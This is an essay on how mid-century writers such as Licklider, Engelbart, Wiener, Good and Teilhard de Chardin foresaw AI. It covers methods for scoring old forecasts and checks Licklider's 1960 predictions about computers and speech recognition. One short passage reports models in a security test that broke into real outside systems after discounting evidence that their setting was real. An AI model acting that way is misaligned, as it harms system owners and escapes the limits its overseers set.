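# How well did early visions of human-computer symbiosis and the global brain predict AI?

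## What did these writers predict, and in what circumstances?

Between the 1940s and the 1990s, three loosely connected groups of writers described a future in which computers would take part in thinking. Some American researchers expected a person and a computer to solve problems together, each supplying what the other lacked, and called this symbiosis. Writers in cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines steer themselves, expected machines to learn, pursue goals and eventually outdo their designers. A French Jesuit, and several systems scientists after him, expected communication networks to join humanity into one planetary mind, which they called the noosphere or the global brain.

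The founding texts date from a time when hardly anyone could use a computer interactively, so it helps to begin with the machines these writers knew.

### Computing around 1960

A large computer in 1960 filled a room and normally ran one job at a time. A researcher usually wrote a program, or asked a programmer to write one, punched it onto cards and handed them to operators, who ran the jobs in batches. The printed answer came back hours or days later, and one mistyped card could mean waiting in the queue again.

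Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with a computer's help. His example showed how delays in computing affected anyone who had to think quickly. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. By the time the commander gets a 20-foot sheet of numbers, which only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation, the battle is long over.

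Economics caused the delay as much as engineering did. Licklider explained that a large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. Engineers were only beginning to build time-sharing systems, in which a computer switches among many users so quickly that each can work with it directly. At most installations, the best equipment for a quick exchange between person and machine was an electric typewriter. Storing any large part of the technical literature would have taken billions of bits of memory, which would have cost billions of dollars at the time.

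Yet some programs of the time already seemed to reason. One, by the IBM researcher Herbert Gelernter, proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes. Writers who expected a great deal from machines therefore had some evidence, though it was narrow.

### Symbiosis and augmentation

Licklider, a psychologist, took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close dependence, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. He expected people and computers to form such a partnership "in not too many years". People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer did the routine work between decisions, fast enough to keep pace with the person's thinking.

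In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. He conceded that a sample of one, who was also the experimenter, proved little. He also thought that machines alone would probably come to dominate thinking in the distant future, and he presented symbiosis as the long and exciting interval before that happened, though people who quote him often leave this out.

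In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) gave the person a more central role. He used "augmentation" to mean raising a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with tools, language and working methods, and he saw no reason why the gains should not match those in travel since horses and sailing boats. He described an architect at a screen three feet across, who lays out a building on a hillside, changes it, and asks the computer whether glare from a window will blind drivers on the road above. The computer finds that one window will do so between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect never waits for the computer, which is striking given that computers then relied on punched cards.

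The Doug Engelbart Institute dates Engelbart's first idea of such a system to 1951, nine years before Licklider's article, so he was not simply Licklider's pupil. It dates his public demonstration of a working system to 1968.

### Cybernetics

Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* recounts that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and several colleagues developed cybernetics during the Second World War, while they were designing a new anti-aircraft cannon. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the gap between its present state and its goal, acts to narrow the gap, and measures again, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gave the standard definition, "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine". The field's appeal lay in this pairing of animal and machine, because if the same principles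 explain a nervous system and a gun, purpose and learning need not be limited to living things.

Wiener published *Cybernetics* in 1948 and spent much of the rest of his life worrying about where it led. His most relevant prediction appears in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), adapted from a December 1959 lecture to American scientists. He expected that learning machines would develop strategies their makers had not foreseen, at a speed their makers could not follow, and that human criticism might come only after the damage. People therefore had to be sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted. Wiener also feared for workers. The journalist Markoff reports in the *New York Times* that Wiener, in an unpublished 1949 piece, predicted a cruel industrial revolution if factories automated without changing how they valued people.

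W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, was more optimistic about machines that surpass their designers. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that engineers could start building them at once. He compared them to the steam engine, which lets a stoker use a little muscle to release far more power than any muscle has. A designer could likewise use a little intelligence to start a process that does far more. Ashby equated intelligence with selection, meaning picking the right answer from all the possible ones. Since a designer can choose the selecting device without making its selections, he saw no barrier in principle to such machines.

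In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good guessed that it would be a very large artificial neural network, a web of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience, and that it would be taught partly by reward and punishment and be fluent in ordinary language.

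Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but later allowed that the human race might become redundant. He did not resolve this tension, and it persists in writing on the subject.

### The noosphere and the global brain

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, based his predictions on evolution. *The Formation of the Noosphere*, first published in 1947, describes a layer of thought growing around the Earth above the layer of living things, which he called the noosphere, from the Greek for mind. He counted radio, television and the new electronic computers among its organs, and expected people to think more and more collectively until humanity reached a single point of shared reflection. He also expected machines to push workers out of factories, and welcomed this because it would free them for research. The Vatican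 suppressed his unorthodox views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955. *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere* (Vidal, 2021) comments on the whole essay and updates its science.

Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* describes two later versions of the idea. Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, published *The Phenomenon of Science* in 1977, whose title paid tribute to Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*. He predicted that people would merge into a global "superbeing" by connecting their nervous systems directly, much as single cells once combined into animals. The British physicist Peter Russell supplied the phrase "global brain" in a book that Heylighen dates to 1982, and put his hopes in meditation and other ways of raising consciousness.

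Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher, applied the idea to the internet. In 1996 he and his doctoral student Johan Bollen proposed that the web could learn from its users if software strengthened the links that people followed often. The same year, he and the mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* describes the global brain as the intelligent network, controlled by nobody, that all people form with their computers and communication links.

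### Shared ideas and a shared disagreement

The groups borrowed from one another unevenly. Licklider paraphrased Wiener when he argued that people should be able to give a computer a goal, as they do with each other, instead of a list of steps. Good cited Ashby, and wrote that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would probably come from people and machines in a close, "symbiotic" relationship, though he preferred the word "biomechanical". The idea of the noosphere began separately, since Teilhard's essay appeared a year before Wiener's book. Turchin and later Heylighen brought cybernetics into it. Heylighen also counted Engelbart among the global brain's ancestors for building the first true hypertext, a system of linked documents.

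Military concerns appear in much of the American work. The Air Force paid for Engelbart's report. Licklider thought it dangerous to count on having more than ten minutes to make a critical decision in war, and Wiener feared that someone would let a learning machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

The writers disagreed about where the new intelligence would be found. Engelbart expected it in a person with better tools, Good in a machine that would surpass people, and the global brain researchers in the network as a whole. Their similar terms can hide this disagreement. Ashby's "intelligence-amplifier" was a machine that finds answers by itself, while Principia Cybernetica Web uses "intelligence amplification" to mean strengthening human intelligence, as opposed to building an independent artificial one. Licklider and Good agreed more than their reputations suggest. Both expected people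 and machines to work as partners first and machines to become superior later, but they differed over which stage deserved the attention.

### Two kinds of forecast

Nearly all of these writers' predictions are qualitative forecasts, which describe what will exist, how it will work or what it will do to people, without probabilities and often without a date. A timeline forecast names the year by which a stated capability will exist. Good made both kinds. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which is a timeline forecast with a rough probability attached. He also expected the machine to be based on a very large neural network, which is a qualitative forecast. Either forecast could prove right even if the other was wrong.

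Most of the others were cautious about dates. Wiener reported his friends' view that machines would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years but declined to give his own estimate. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. He calculated that this left perhaps 15 years to use symbiosis, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Teilhard de Chardin allowed several million years for the noosphere to complete itself. Scoring such visions requires first breaking them into separate claims.

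Checking these early predictions is useful because much of the current debate about AI also rests on qualitative forecasts. People argue over whether AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, whether they will design their own successors, and whether people will end up as partners or bystanders. Writers were asking much the same questions around 1960. Good's intelligence explosion is now often called the singularity. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* remarks on how closely passages of Wiener's article match the themes of current debate about AI risk. The match could mean that Wiener understood something true about learning machines, or only that the worry is old. The record since 1960 helps somewhat in deciding between these explanations.

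### AI in December 2026

The AI systems at issue today are mostly large language models. To build one, a developer trains a neural network, which has a vast number of adjustable values, on a very large amount of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments, and training adjusts the values slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. After many such adjustments, the network can continue almost any text sensibly. Developers then train it further by rewarding it for following instructions and solving problems correctly.

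An AI agent is such a model run in a loop. A person gives it a goal, and the model proposes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step. This can go on for hours with little supervision.

By December 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. People's control over AI is less secure than its capabilities. *An alignment assessment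 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted the evidence that their surroundings were real.

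## How can a vision without dates or probabilities be scored?

Weather forecasters attach probabilities to their predictions, which makes the predictions easy to score. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Licklider, Teilhard de Chardin and most of the others gave no probabilities, and often no date by which to check whether a prediction had come true. Scoring them therefore takes judgement, and scorers differ widely. Graders have put the accuracy of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil at 7, 42 and 86 per cent. Much of that gap comes from decisions about what to count, which a scorer can at least make openly and in advance.

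### From a vision to a checkable claim

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, proposed a set of tools for this work. They count as a prediction any statement about future AI that could turn out false, and they sort predictions into four types:

- Timelines are dated forecasts, for example that a machine will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation, by 2000.
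- Scenarios are conditional. If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
- Plans promise that a particular method will work, for example that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI.
- Issues and metastatements cover the problems that any approach will meet, arguments that AI is impossible, and claims about the field as a whole.

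The founding texts contain all four types. Good's intelligence explosion is a scenario, because it describes what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, while his guess that one would be built in the twentieth century is a timeline. Engelbart's report is largely a plan, and Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes is an issue. The type affects the scoring, because a scenario whose condition nobody has yet met is untested rather than wrong.

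Armstrong and colleagues also list six ways of arriving at a prediction. A causal model predicts an outcome from the forces that produce it. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it, such as Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Taking the "outside view" means predicting that a case will turn out like similar past cases. The other three are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement.

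Their evidence on judgement is discouraging, at least for dates. They used a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Leaving aside dates after 2100, the experts' dates had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. Over a third of the forecasters predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. Experts in any field do badly without prompt feedback, and people predicting AI got almost none.

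Many texts contain no obvious prediction, so a scorer has to extract one. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine, unlike a person, could not recognise the truth of certain sentences about itself that it cannot prove. No performance by a machine would clearly refute him. Armstrong and colleagues extracted a weaker, testable prediction from the intuition behind his argument, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. They also did this with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding a word. The prediction they drew from Searle's intuitions was that a team building AI from brain-like components has a better chance of success than one copying only the mind's functions.

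The extracted claim is usually smaller than the one the reader started with, and the original author may disown it. A scorer can also cheat by weakening a favourite writer's claim until it is safe or exaggerating a rival's until it is absurd. Armstrong and colleagues recommend choosing the most reasonable version of the claim that could be false, and only then checking it against events.

The counterfactual resiliency check tests the reasoning behind a forecast. The scorer imagines that history had gone slightly differently and considers whether the forecaster's model would still have held. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" put biological evolution, technology and computing on one accelerating curve. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed complex life by millions of years, so a law that fixes the schedule of evolution contradicts much of what biologists and geologists believe.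 The law does much better when it is applied only to computing, because it is hard to imagine a technological civilisation of the past fifty years in which computers did not improve exponentially.

The check was meant for models, but it also helps in judging a prediction that has already come true. The writer deserves less credit for understanding if the outcome depended on an accident, such as the enthusiasm of one official with a budget, than if most slightly different histories would have had the same outcome. Some of these writers had such budgets or influenced people who did, and a later section discusses forecasts that cause their own success.

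### Scoring three science-fiction writers

Armstrong and colleagues studied a handful of famous cases closely, while Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reported a count of hundreds of predictions in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (June 2022). He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that people are hopeless at predicting the far future. He therefore commissioned Arb, a research consultancy, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He picked them because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right, and he excluded their fiction.

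Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction, then searched them by pattern-matching and by hand. The scorers dropped anything unrelated to technology. Most predictions had no clear date, so the scorers generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. They gave a prediction 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. They also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to go on.

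The results below cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the middle group | Right, out of all | Difficult ones right, leaving out the middle group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
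| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works, and that people would view documents and photographs on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two off the road. Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid but hard to judge, and Heinlein poor. He called the overall record "fine", but admitted that no benchmark exists for that judgment. He argued that writers guessing casually got nearly half of some hard questions right, so today's more careful forecasts about AI deserve consideration even if they do no better.

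He also distinguished overconfident forecasts from uninformative ones. In *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener (not the founder of cybernetics) sounded nearly certain of their forecasts but got about 45 per cent of them right. A reader can discount the certainty and still learn something from the forecasts.

Karnofsky's percentages leave out the middle group, and a stricter grader objected that a near miss is still a miss. Counting the whole group as failures lowers Asimov's score from 44 to 35 per cent, but this is too harsh because some of those cases are merely unclear. Tentative wording is a bigger problem. Arb gave full marks to two passages that could not have turned out false, one in which the writer only wondered whether computers would make professional sport duller and another on what computers "may well" do for human creativity. Such cases weaken the totals more than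 the comparison between the three writers, because Arb scored all three by the same rules.

### Three scores for Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years, and he has published many others. The figure of 86 per cent comes from a review he commissioned himself, which credited him with 127 of 147 predictions, 115 of them correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Both Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who repeated the figure, had an interest in a high score, because they had founded Singularity University together. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, it charged executives $15,000 for nine days of training, and such ventures depended on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision.

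Armstrong and colleagues split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate as many as they wished, in random order. Predictions had until 2011 to come true. The volunteers made 531 assessments, rating 27 per cent true and 15 per cent weakly true, which gives the 42 per cent. They rated 14 per cent weakly false and 32 per cent false, and could not decide on the rest. Armstrong and colleagues called Kurzweil's predictions "surprisingly good", because many were specific, but found his self-assessment very inaccurate. Only one volunteer rated all 172 statements, so the total depends heavily on a few people's opinions.

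The 7 per cent came from the same strict grader who objected to Arb's near misses. This grader used a different list, the Wikipedia one that Diamandis had cited, with target dates from 1985 to 2019. The grader took each sentence as written and accepted 4 of 59 predictions. Kurzweil had written that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Only the book size was right, and the whole prediction failed because he wrote "and". A prediction that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019 failed for the same reason, although neural networks were by then.

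A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a post reporting the volunteers' verdicts, pointed out that graders divide the same text into predictions differently and disagree over whether "X is Y" means always, usually, or at least once. Kurzweil's 2009 list would get a different score if the four sizes of computer counted as four predictions.

Adding up votes can mislead. When 34 volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 12 per cent of their votes were "true", but only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average rating that rounded to "true". People have mistaken the 12 per cent for the share of predictions that were rated true. By either measure, his predictions did worse at twenty years than at ten. Karnofsky reports that 52 per cent of the verdicts were "false".

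The 86 per cent figure deserves little trust. Of the other two, one measures how often Kurzweil was roughly right about 2009, and the other measures how often he was right if taken literally. Neither measures his accuracy in general, and neither means much without the list of predictions behind it.

### Heinlein and the Moon

In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong. A reader objected that Heinlein was writing eight years before Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and that people did travel in space within fifty years. Arb's data collector replied that, in context, Heinlein meant ordinary people travelling in large numbers. Just before the remark, a husband and wife discuss visiting an elderly aunt who has moved to the Moon, and he tells his wife that when she is the aunt's age, she will go there and like it.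 The reader found a copy of the essay and largely agreed, but noted that Heinlein could still have insisted on the literal sense.

Context can also lower a writer's score. Heinlein expected one electronic "brain" to control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots, then changed it to "ambiguous" after the same reader complained. The reader was right to consider it a clear miss, because Heinlein meant central control of routine flights.

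In the space-travel case, both sides had a point because Heinlein's passage contains two predictions. He predicted that people would travel in space well before 1999, and they have done so since 1961. He also predicted that space travel would become ordinary enough for the old and frail to retire to the Moon, which nobody has done. A single verdict on both predictions hides that he was right about the technology and wrong about how it would be used.

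Human graders disagree a lot, and language models can also be inconsistent. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested GPT-4o and o1 for the organisation Sage by having them extract the predictions from a single Asimov article and score them by Arb's rubric. On different runs, GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions and o1 found between 12 and 17. In the run Spicer reports, the model found 15 predictions, compared with Arb's 14. Ten of Arb's predictions matched the model's, and 7 of those 10 received identical scores.

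The result is promising for such a cheap method, but ten predictions is a tiny sample, and Spicer had adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's. Agreeing with Arb also doesn't make a score accurate, as the autopilot case shows. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably be more consistent, but someone would still have to decide how strictly to read Heinlein.

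### What flatters an old forecast

Vague wording helps a writer when the grader is charitable, and hindsight helps in a less obvious way. Once something has happened, people tend to think it was bound to happen, and even falsely remember having predicted it. Armstrong and colleagues advise scorers to set aside what happened later, judge a claim by the knowledge of its time, and use only the original text, not the author's later explanations. They also warn of the halo effect, in which admiration for a person spreads to that person's predictions. To counter it, they suggest imagining that someone else made the prediction, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. This is worth doing with writers as admired as Licklider and Wiener.

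Survivorship bias is harder to correct. People still read *Man-Computer Symbiosis* partly because much of it sounds familiar, while hardly anyone reprints the confident articles of 1960 that came to nothing. Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias by choosing writers for their fame as entertainers, though a reader pointed out that authors whose futures had aged badly might never have become classics. The strict grader also ran into this problem. The futurists on an independently compiled list did badly, and the best of those scored reached only 10 per cent. The accurate predictors, including a software engineer who got about half of nine predictions right, came from the grader's own memory, as the grader admitted. Licklider, Engelbart, Wiener and Good are famous, and no scoring method can undo that selection. Scoring the failures in the same texts as carefully as the successes does help, as does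 comparing rival forecasts from the same years.

Finally, writers get credit for predicting what everyone already expected. Among Kurzweil's few successes on the strict list were his predictions that cochlear implants, already spreading when he wrote, would continue to spread and that the global economy would not collapse. Heinlein's successes included his prediction that there would be no time travel.

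### The scoring scheme

Following these lessons, the scorer first splits a vision into claims, breaking up any joined by "and", and labels each claim by kind.

| Kind of claim | What the writer predicted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What will exist | Machines that play master-level chess |
| Mechanism | How it will work | Good: an ultraintelligent machine will be a very large neural network |
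| Date | When it will arrive | Good: probably within the twentieth century |
| Consequence | What it will do to people and society | Teilhard de Chardin: automation will free factory workers for research |

Each claim then receives one of four verdicts. A hit is true of the world today, read as a careful contemporary of the writer would have read it. A partial hit is true only of some people or places, or in a weaker form than the writer gave it. A miss is a claim that events have contradicted or whose deadline has passed. A claim is unscorable if nothing could count against it, or if it has not come true and the writer set no deadline. Licklider's "in not too many years" is a loose deadline, but after more than sixty years it has passed, whereas Teilhard de Chardin's period of several million years has hardly begun.

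The date of scoring matters more in AI than in most fields. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke wrote that engineers were working on computers that program computers, and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain. Arb scored this 0. AI agents now write software, so the capability claim is a hit, but the date claim is still a miss and the retraining claim needs separate evidence. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues could still write that none of the tasks set for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the founding conference of AI, had been completed, and those tasks included using language. All verdicts here are therefore as of December 2026, and a prediction that came true late is marked wrong only on its date.

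Each verdict includes a note on whether other specialists of the time were already predicting the same thing. The note doesn't use Arb's five grades of difficulty because they require more knowledge of past opinion than is available in most cases. A correct prediction that was common at the time is evidence that the writer was well informed, but only an unusual one suggests foresight, and even that could be luck.

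The scheme produces no overall percentage, because anyone could raise or lower Licklider's score by dividing his sentences differently. Kurzweil's three scores also depended on how the graders divided his sentences.

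## How accurate was Licklider's 1960 forecast of the machines themselves?

Part 5 of *Man-Computer Symbiosis* is the easiest part of the article to check. Licklider lists what engineers would have to supply before a person and a computer could think together: computers that many people can share, large memories, fast ways of searching them, languages that suit both partners, and better input and output equipment. He also passes on some estimates of how long this would take. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, graded the article with 63 years of hindsight. His grades are a useful second opinion, though some are already out of date.

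### Shared computers

Licklider proposed time-sharing as a way to deal with the cost of computers. Building on that idea, he suggested that in 10 or 15 years there might be a "thinking center" that combined the functions of a library with those of a symbiotic computer. He also imagined a network of these centers, connected to each other by wide-band lines and to individual users by leased wires. The users would split the cost of the gigantic memories and sophisticated programs.

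Karpathy equates the thinking centre with cloud computing, in which people use distant machines over a network, and judges the prediction correct. The two match closely, including in their economics. The match would have looked weaker in 1990, when people had moved much of their computing to unshared personal computers. The largest language models have since strengthened the case for sharing, because they need more hardware than most individuals could afford.

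Licklider's date was less accurate. By 1975 the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the internet, connected computers across the United States. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, traces it partly to Licklider's own idea of a network of thinking centres. But the Arpanet did not serve as a library, and most readers had nothing like an online library until the web arrived in the 1990s.

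### What a computer would hold

Licklider predicted that "we shall not store all the technical and scientific papers in computer memory." He thought computers might store the numerical parts and the references, but books would remain important, and computers would help people find, deliver and return them. Books have survived, but he was wrong about papers. Publishers now routinely issue scientific papers electronically, and Google and Bing had indexed the entire web by the time Huang, Baker and Reddy wrote *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*.

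Licklider misjudged the price of memory. He estimated that billions of bits would cost billions of dollars "unless things change markedly". They did change, and a phone with 128 gigabytes of storage now holds about a trillion bits. His warning elsewhere in the article, that computers were improving almost daily and general statements about them were hazardous, also applied to this estimate.

He also expected permanent memory to become increasingly important. He described "indelible" memory, which a computer could write once but never erase, and "published" memory, which would arrive with its contents already fixed. This forecast was very accurate for the mid-1990s, when publishers sold encyclopaedias and software on CD-ROM. Cheap rewritable memory and fast networks have since largely replaced such discs.

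He did better at predicting how people would want to find information. He asked for retrieval "both by name and by pattern" that was much faster than reading through memory in order, and search engines now provide both kinds of retrieval.

### Screens, walls and company presidents

Licklider complained that no computer offered anything as convenient as a pencil and doodle pad. He wanted a desk surface on which the person and the computer could both draw and write. The person would sketch a graph or a rough table layout, and the computer would tidy it up and replace the handwriting (perhaps only clear block capitals) with type. Working with it would be much like working with another engineer who was a precise draftsman and a "lightning calculator".

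Karpathy describes the interface Licklider imagined as something like a large multiplayer iPad and calls it a major misprediction. Text dominated for decades, the keyboard and mouse became the standard input devices, and most people work alone at a screen. He suspects that Licklider imagined computers copying the tools he knew, pencil and paper.

That verdict merges two proposals, a desk surface for one person and a wall display for a team. Licklider proposed the wall display for people who jointly control vehicles whose movements affect one another, and control rooms do have such displays. The desk surface exists too, as a tablet that turns stylus handwriting into type. But Licklider was wrong when he wrote that effective interaction would require a shared drawing surface, since people then worked effectively with computers for decades without one.

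His forecast about business was worse. He thought a company president would want a symbiotic association with a computer "only as an avocation", meaning a hobby, because business usually moves slowly enough to leave time for briefings and conferences. He therefore expected computer specialists to be the ones who dealt directly with computers in offices. He also thought that one could hardly take a president away from work to learn to type, but presidents and nearly everyone else in the office did learn. Even if reading email does not count as symbiosis, he was wrong about the specialists. Licklider assumed that people would use a computer themselves only when they had no time to ask somebody else, and he did not foresee that using one would become easier than asking.

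Karpathy also criticizes the article's military emphasis, since most computing now happens in business and consumer products. Licklider didn't forecast how computing would be divided between military and civilian uses, so this is a criticism of his examples. He did predict that military control centres would need speech recognition. The armed forces have found some uses for it, such as helping F-16 pilots in flight, but the main demand came from elsewhere.

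### Speech recognition as a test case

Licklider thought that real-time conversation with a computer would take a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, half of them basic English and half technical terms. Acousticians and linguists agreed that nobody could build a speech recogniser with that vocabulary in 1960. But several organisations would "happily undertake" to develop one on a five-year basis, provided that people spoke clearly, in dictation style and without unusual accents. Two or three years earlier, the estimate had been ten or fifteen years. Licklider was reporting the optimism of others "in some quarters", but he gave no sign of doubting it.

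The five years ended in 1965, when Lindgren surveyed the field in *Machine recognition of human language* and found the recognition of natural speech "still far away". IEEE's *Speech Recognition* (2021) quotes John Pierce of Bell Labs, who held much the same view of general-purpose recognition in 1969. The best results were still modest. Vicens (1969), in *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer*, described a Stanford program that recognised 561 words and short sentences with 92 per cent accuracy for one speaker after three rounds of training. It took 16 or 17 seconds to recognise each one.

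In 1971 ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme to recognise 1,000 spoken words by 1976. Dag Spicer's history for the Computer History Museum, *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (2021), credits a Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy with meeting the goal. Frederick Jelinek, who led a rival group at IBM, was unimpressed because the ARPA sentences came from an artificial grammar. By his measure of difficulty, the recogniser faced the equivalent of only two equally likely choices for each next word (*The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, 2009).

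Rosenberg, Rabiner and Wilpon (1982), in *Speaker Trained Recognition of Large Vocabularies of Isolated Words*, then tested a Bell Labs recogniser on 1,109 words of Basic English, roughly half as many as Licklider had asked for. Six people trained the system to their own voices and spoke the words one at a time. Its error rate averaged 20.8 per cent and ranged from 6 per cent for the best speaker to 43.3 per cent for the worst. The researchers doubted that such large vocabularies would be practical.

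A year later IBM went far beyond 2,000 words. In *Recognition of isolated-word sentences from a 5000-word vocabulary office correspondence task*, Bahl, Cole and colleagues (1983) used the 5,000 most frequent words in a collection of office memoranda and letters. Six speakers, pausing between words, each read 100 sentences to train the system and 20 more to test it. The group reported 94.5 per cent of the words correct. According to Jelinek, the system ran in essentially real time by 1984, as the group had promised IBM's management. Apart from the pauses, these conditions resemble those that Licklider's organisations had asked for. The recogniser therefore took about 23 years instead of five, longer than even the older estimate of ten or fifteen. It also served office workers dictating letters, who Licklider thought had the least need of it.

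Karpathy writes that speech recognition took "62 years instead of 5". He is counting to 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper, a system good enough for casual use by almost anyone. Nobody in Licklider's article promised that in five years, though 2022 is a fair date for when talking to computers became easy. Other thresholds give earlier dates. Dragon NaturallySpeaking let consumers dictate without pauses in 1997, after some training, and by 2017 the best systems had an error rate of about 5 per cent, which Dag Spicer describes as human-level.

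### Recognising speech without understanding it

Licklider's reason for optimism about speech recognition was more accurate than his estimate. He reported that quite a few workers felt sophisticated programs could recognise speech well "even without the aid of much substantive knowledge of speech signals and processes". Most of the later history supports this claim about how recognition could be done.

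The 1971 study group whose report shaped ARPA's programme took the opposite view. Its chairman, the AI pioneer Allen Newell, and his colleagues recommended bringing many more sources of knowledge to bear, from acoustics up to meaning. Jelinek's group at IBM had little such knowledge to bring. When it started, only four of its members knew anything about speech. It treated recognition as a problem in probability. Given a sound A, the system looks for the word sequence W that makes this product largest:

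P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that a person speaking those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability of the words themselves, whatever the sound. IBM's researchers coined the term "language model" for the part that supplies the second factor, which they estimated by counting how often each word followed the two before it in a large body of text. These counts let the system distinguish "two", "too" and "to", which sound identical. *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, 1987) gives the example "Twenty two people are too many to speak to", which the system transcribed without difficulty.

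Linguistic knowledge repeatedly failed to help. A linguist in the group offered to "just make a little grammar" and never did. Later the researchers added parts of speech to the model and were disappointed to see no improvement. Huang, Baker and Reddy, who had worked on speech for decades, consider statistical learning, together with computing power and large amounts of training data, the most significant force behind the field's progress. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton cites speech as one of several cases in which learning and computation worked better than human expertise.

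The claim needs qualifying, because IBM's systems still relied on a dictionary that spelled out how each word sounds, and for decades most recognisers took in sound through measurements that people had designed. Networks learned their own features from raw audio only later, as Nottingham explains in *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On* with a system from 2020. Even so, the remark went against what many specialists believed even ten years later. It was also probably the source of the wrong date, because programs that learn from data need a lot of data and computation, and nobody had enough of either in 1960.

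### Courses and goals

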